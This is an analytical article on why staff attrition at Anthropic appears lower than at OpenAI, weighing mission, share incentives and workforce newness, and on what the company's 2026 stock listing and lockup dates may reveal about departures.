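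Suppose, for example, that nobody leaves in their first year and 15% of everyone else leaves each year. At a company growing 152% a year, about 40% of the staff (1 ÷ 2.52) have been there for more than a year, so overall attrition is about 6%. With the same departure rates, a company growing 10% a year would have attrition of nearly 14%, or slightly less after allowing for people who had already left.

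But the newness of its staff can't explain much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, because OpenAI has also grown quickly. At the 97% annual growth Zeki estimated for OpenAI, the same assumptions predict annual attrition of about 8%, only two percentage points higher than for Anthropic. Measured against average headcount, Zeki's figures imply 4% for Anthropic and 14% for OpenAI, a gap of ten points. Even if the real gap is only five points, most of it needs another explanation.

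The newness of Anthropic's workforce can't explain the 80% figure, because a two-year retention rate covers the same length of time for every employee and so isn't affected by the influx of later hires. The assumption that people rarely leave in their first year may also be wrong, since evidence from other technology companies suggests that recent hires leave faster than established staff. If so, a new workforce would make Anthropic's attrition look worse.

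So newness probably explains some of the low attrition in Zeki's data, but mission, money or luck would have to explain the older two-year figure. Neither Anthropic nor SignalFire has published anything that separates the effect of mission from that of money.

### Arrivals and departures in 2026

Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic in May 2026. Clive Chan moved there from OpenAI in June, and Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic the same month. These moves are consistent with the net flow toward Anthropic in SignalFire's 2025 figures.

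Neither of the two best-known people to leave joined a rival. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September and left the AI industry. Coxon announced his decision in a thread on X, and The Wall Street Journal reported it first, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

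Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He worked at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. In the thread he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He told the Journal that the safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

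Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low. Hubinger stayed at the company, so two people with the same fears about AI can disagree about whether to work there. This makes the mission a less reliable reason to stay than Anthropic's recruiters suggest.

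State of AI found it implausible that Coxon's resignation was a publicity stunt before the listing, as some people suspected, because no bank selling the shares would want such headlines. It suggested that a lab that recruits people who take the risk of extinction seriously will sometimes lose them over that risk. Coxon kept up his criticism and, Nolan reported, spoke on 19 November to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously.

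His case also doesn't easily fit an explanation based only on money. He left about ten weeks before the listing, after less than nine months at Anthropic, so if his shares followed the usual vesting schedule, he hadn't yet earned any.

None of this is enough to estimate a departure rate. If 7% of the 2,300 people at Anthropic in late 2025 left over the next year, that would be about 160 people. The public knows the names of very few people who have left, and those who resign in protest are far more likely to make the news than those who leave quietly for a better job or a long break.

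### What should happen now that staff can sell

The three explanations lead to different predictions about who will leave after the listing on 19 November, and when:

| Explanation | Who should leave | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and culture | Few people, mostly those who lose faith in the company | After decisions they object to |
| Rising shares that were hard to sell | Long-serving staff with valuable stock | As they become free to sell, or if the price stops rising |
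| A new workforce | Those who joined in 2025 and 2026 | Gradually, as they pass their first and second anniversaries |

The predictions overlap in places. Someone who believes in the mission might sell their shares and leave to fund or do safety research elsewhere, and in a count of departures this would look like evidence for the money explanation. People who have pledged most of their stock to charity may also have as much reason as anyone else to wait for it, because they want to give away as much as possible.

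Employees can't yet sell most of their holdings. Anthropic allowed current and former staff, along with some directors and consultants, to sell from the first day of trading, but capped the total at 10% of the group's restricted holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) put the maximum at 315 million shares. At the second day's closing price of $88.30, those shares were worth about $28 billion, roughly five times the size of the February sale.

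More shares become available for sale on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, though some of these belong to investors and business partners. A much larger number become available after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. If people were staying mainly because they couldn't sell, noticeably more early employees should leave in the first half of 2027.

The evidence so far is thin. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, but MarketWatch points out that outsiders can't tell how many of those shares employees sold. Two weeks is also too short for a change in departures to show up on LinkedIn, especially among people waiting for the next release date.

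Employees were able to sell shares in the February sale, and no visible wave of departures followed. This is weak evidence against the idea that they were only staying until they could sell. But Anthropic's valuation was still rising, so employees with unvested stock still had a strong financial reason to stay.

A falling share price would be a better test of that incentive. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, only 6% above the listing price. People who joined in 2024 still have very large gains at that price. Someone who joined in the autumn of 2026, with stock priced near the listing, has gained little or nothing and would give up much less by moving to a rival. If the price stays flat and these newer employees still don't leave, mission and culture will look like a much stronger explanation for Anthropic's retention.

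Data firms could already produce a much better baseline than the 80% figure. Anthropic added about 640 people, net, between late 2023 and the end of 2024, and nearly all of them will have reached their second anniversary by the end of 2026. At a retention rate near 80%, the standard error for a group that size would be about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the original group of 85. The larger group also spent almost all of its first two years at the company before the listing. People who joined in 2025 will reach two years during 2027, after they've had a chance to sell shares, so comparing the two groups would give the first reasonable estimate of how much the shares affected retention.
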